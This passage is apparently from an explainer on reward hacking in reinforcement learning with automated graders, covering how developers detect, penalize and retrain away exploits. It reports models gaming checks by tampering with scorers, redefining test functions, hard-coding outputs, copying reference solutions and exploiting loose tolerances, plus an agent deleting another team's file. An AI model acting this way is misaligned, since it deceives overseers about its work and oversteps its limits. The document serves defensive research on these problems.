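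Their test grades the same answer again on a reworded puzzle with the same logic. If the trains are renamed, the rule still works but the list fails. Helff and colleagues found such shortcuts in models trained by reinforcement learning on automatic graders, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral.

Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled training runs are better evidence that the grader was the cause. Training with the ordinary check produced the shortcuts, and training with the restated puzzles eliminated them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250, so a plot of both would have revealed the problem.

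A similar test could expose programs that hard-code the expected outputs. It is less useful for catching answers that exploit a numerical tolerance, because an answer that is 4% too high in meters is also 4% too high in feet.

### Wrong passes that are not cheating

An output may pass the training grader and fail the strict one because the task is flawed. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing attempts at agent benchmarks, and the unearned passes included wrong or incomplete work that the grader accepted. In those cases, the developer needs to improve the check. If the agent deliberately bypassed the task, the developer has to close the loophole it used.

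Most uses of a numerical tolerance would be classified as not proven to be cheating, because the transcript shows only an ordinary calculation with a slightly wrong result.

In the audit, one language model labeled each pass and another challenged the label. If they disagreed, a further model made the final decision, a process that changed 7.9% of the labels. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose and then fell across model generations:

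| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Agents often got the reference solution from the project's version history. Luo and colleagues didn't give all the models the same conditions, such as network access, so the rates don't isolate differences between models. The tasks that dropped out explain little of the decline in Anthropic's rate, which still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed.

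### Overt cheating in current models

Tests of finished models can show how readily the models cheat when a task offers an opportunity. The AI security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

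| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test counts acts such as tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using. Small differences in the results mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

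Such acts leave traces in a transcript, but an answer that is 4% off does not, so a model with a rate of 0.8% could still have learned to exploit a loose tolerance.

The same limit applies to automatic detectors. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark where coding agents can hard-code answers or edit the tests, found that language-model judges detect unambiguous cheating very well and that extra hidden tests add little. Extra tests are likely to matter more when an agent exploits slack in the grader's tolerance, because the agent's process may look entirely honest.

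### Tightening the grader and retraining

Developers usually repair the grader by tightening the rule or adding a check, and then train again. If they have logged the distances, they can recalculate old rewards under the new limit to see which past rollouts it would reject.

Testing a repair also requires new attempts. In Luo and colleagues' repair cases, blocking a recorded exploit wasn't always enough, because the agent could reach the same hidden information by another route. They therefore replayed the old exploit, ran new attempts and audited any new passes against the original standard. If no honest attempt passed after the repair, they didn't consider the task ready for use.

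Training can continue from the current weights or from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. An earlier checkpoint is often better, because a policy that has learned to give near misses may rarely produce the exact answers a stricter grader rewards.

| Exact answers from the policy | Groups of eight with at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

The strict reward helps to choose the checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training judge's reward was highest near the end of the run, so choosing the checkpoint by that reward would have given a worse model.

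### Penalizing or removing flagged rollouts

A developer who can't fix the grader immediately can flag suspicious rollouts and either lower their reward or leave them out of the update. For example, if a group of eight has two correct rollouts, three flagged near misses and three plainly wrong answers, a penalty equal to the full reward would leave the near misses with zero reward.

| Treatment | Advantage, correct | Advantage, flagged | Advantage, plainly wrong |
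|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Remove flagged rollouts | +1.22 | No direct push | −0.82 |
| Penalize flagged rollouts | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A public benchmark compared these treatments on programming problems whose grader had a deliberate loophole. Qwen3-4B could earn the full reward by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without treatment, the share of solutions that did this without solving the problem rose from about 0.1% to 79% in 200 training steps.

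With a perfect detector, penalties reduced the exploit rate to about zero, and removal reduced it to 0.9%. Neither reduced coding ability. Removal was slightly less effective because correct solutions that also redefined the function still earned rewards, so redefinition kept becoming more common.

With less accurate detectors, penalizing flagged rollouts still suppressed the exploit better than removing them, but it did more damage to coding ability. The extra damage makes sense because a penalty pushes the policy away from correct rollouts that the detector flags by mistake, while removal only discards them. A language model used as a detector recognized 67% of exploits in stored examples but only about 50% during training, so developers should also check the detector on new rollouts.

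The benchmark's exploit was tampering. To detect outputs that exploit a loose tolerance, the detector would be a strict grader. If it checks every rollout and cancels the reward for each wrong output it catches, the result is the same as training on the strict grader's verdicts. Flagging is therefore most useful when the strict grader checks only some rollouts.

### Using a perfect grader now and then

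Egashira and colleagues tested another way to use an expensive check sparingly. They trained with the faulty grader most of the time and switched to a perfect one at regular intervals.

| Problem with the faulty grader alone | Perfect grader every 10 steps | Perfect grader every 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Mostly became a delay | |
| Collapse | Still collapsed, slightly more slowly | No collapse |

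A run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 128,000 outputs. The perfect grader has to score 12,800 of them if it is used on every tenth step, and 64,000 if it is used on every second step.

When a run plateaus, the faulty grader eventually accepts everything and no longer changes the policy, so even rare updates from the perfect grader can make progress. In the collapsing runs, the faulty grader rewarded an output style that made the arithmetic worse, so most updates pushed the policy in the wrong direction and the occasional correct ones couldn't make up for them.

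### Why a habit can outlast the fix

Even when the perfect grader restored accuracy, the models usually kept the feature that had fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader's false positive rate still rose to 1. A correct answer that contains a harmless keyword earns the full reward from both graders, so training does not remove the keyword. If the developer then went back to using only the faulty grader, it would again accept every wrong answer with that feature.

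A habit of exploiting graders may also carry over to other tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new kinds. When not asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. Repairing one grader would not remove this tendency on other tasks.

These models learned from explicit examples of exploits, so the result may not apply to a policy that gradually learned to exploit a tolerance. A developer can test for this by giving the repaired policy a different kind of task and scoring it with both a loose and a strict grader. If the gap between the two scores is larger than it was for the untrained model, retraining from a checkpoint saved before the exploitation began is safer than continuing with the current weights.
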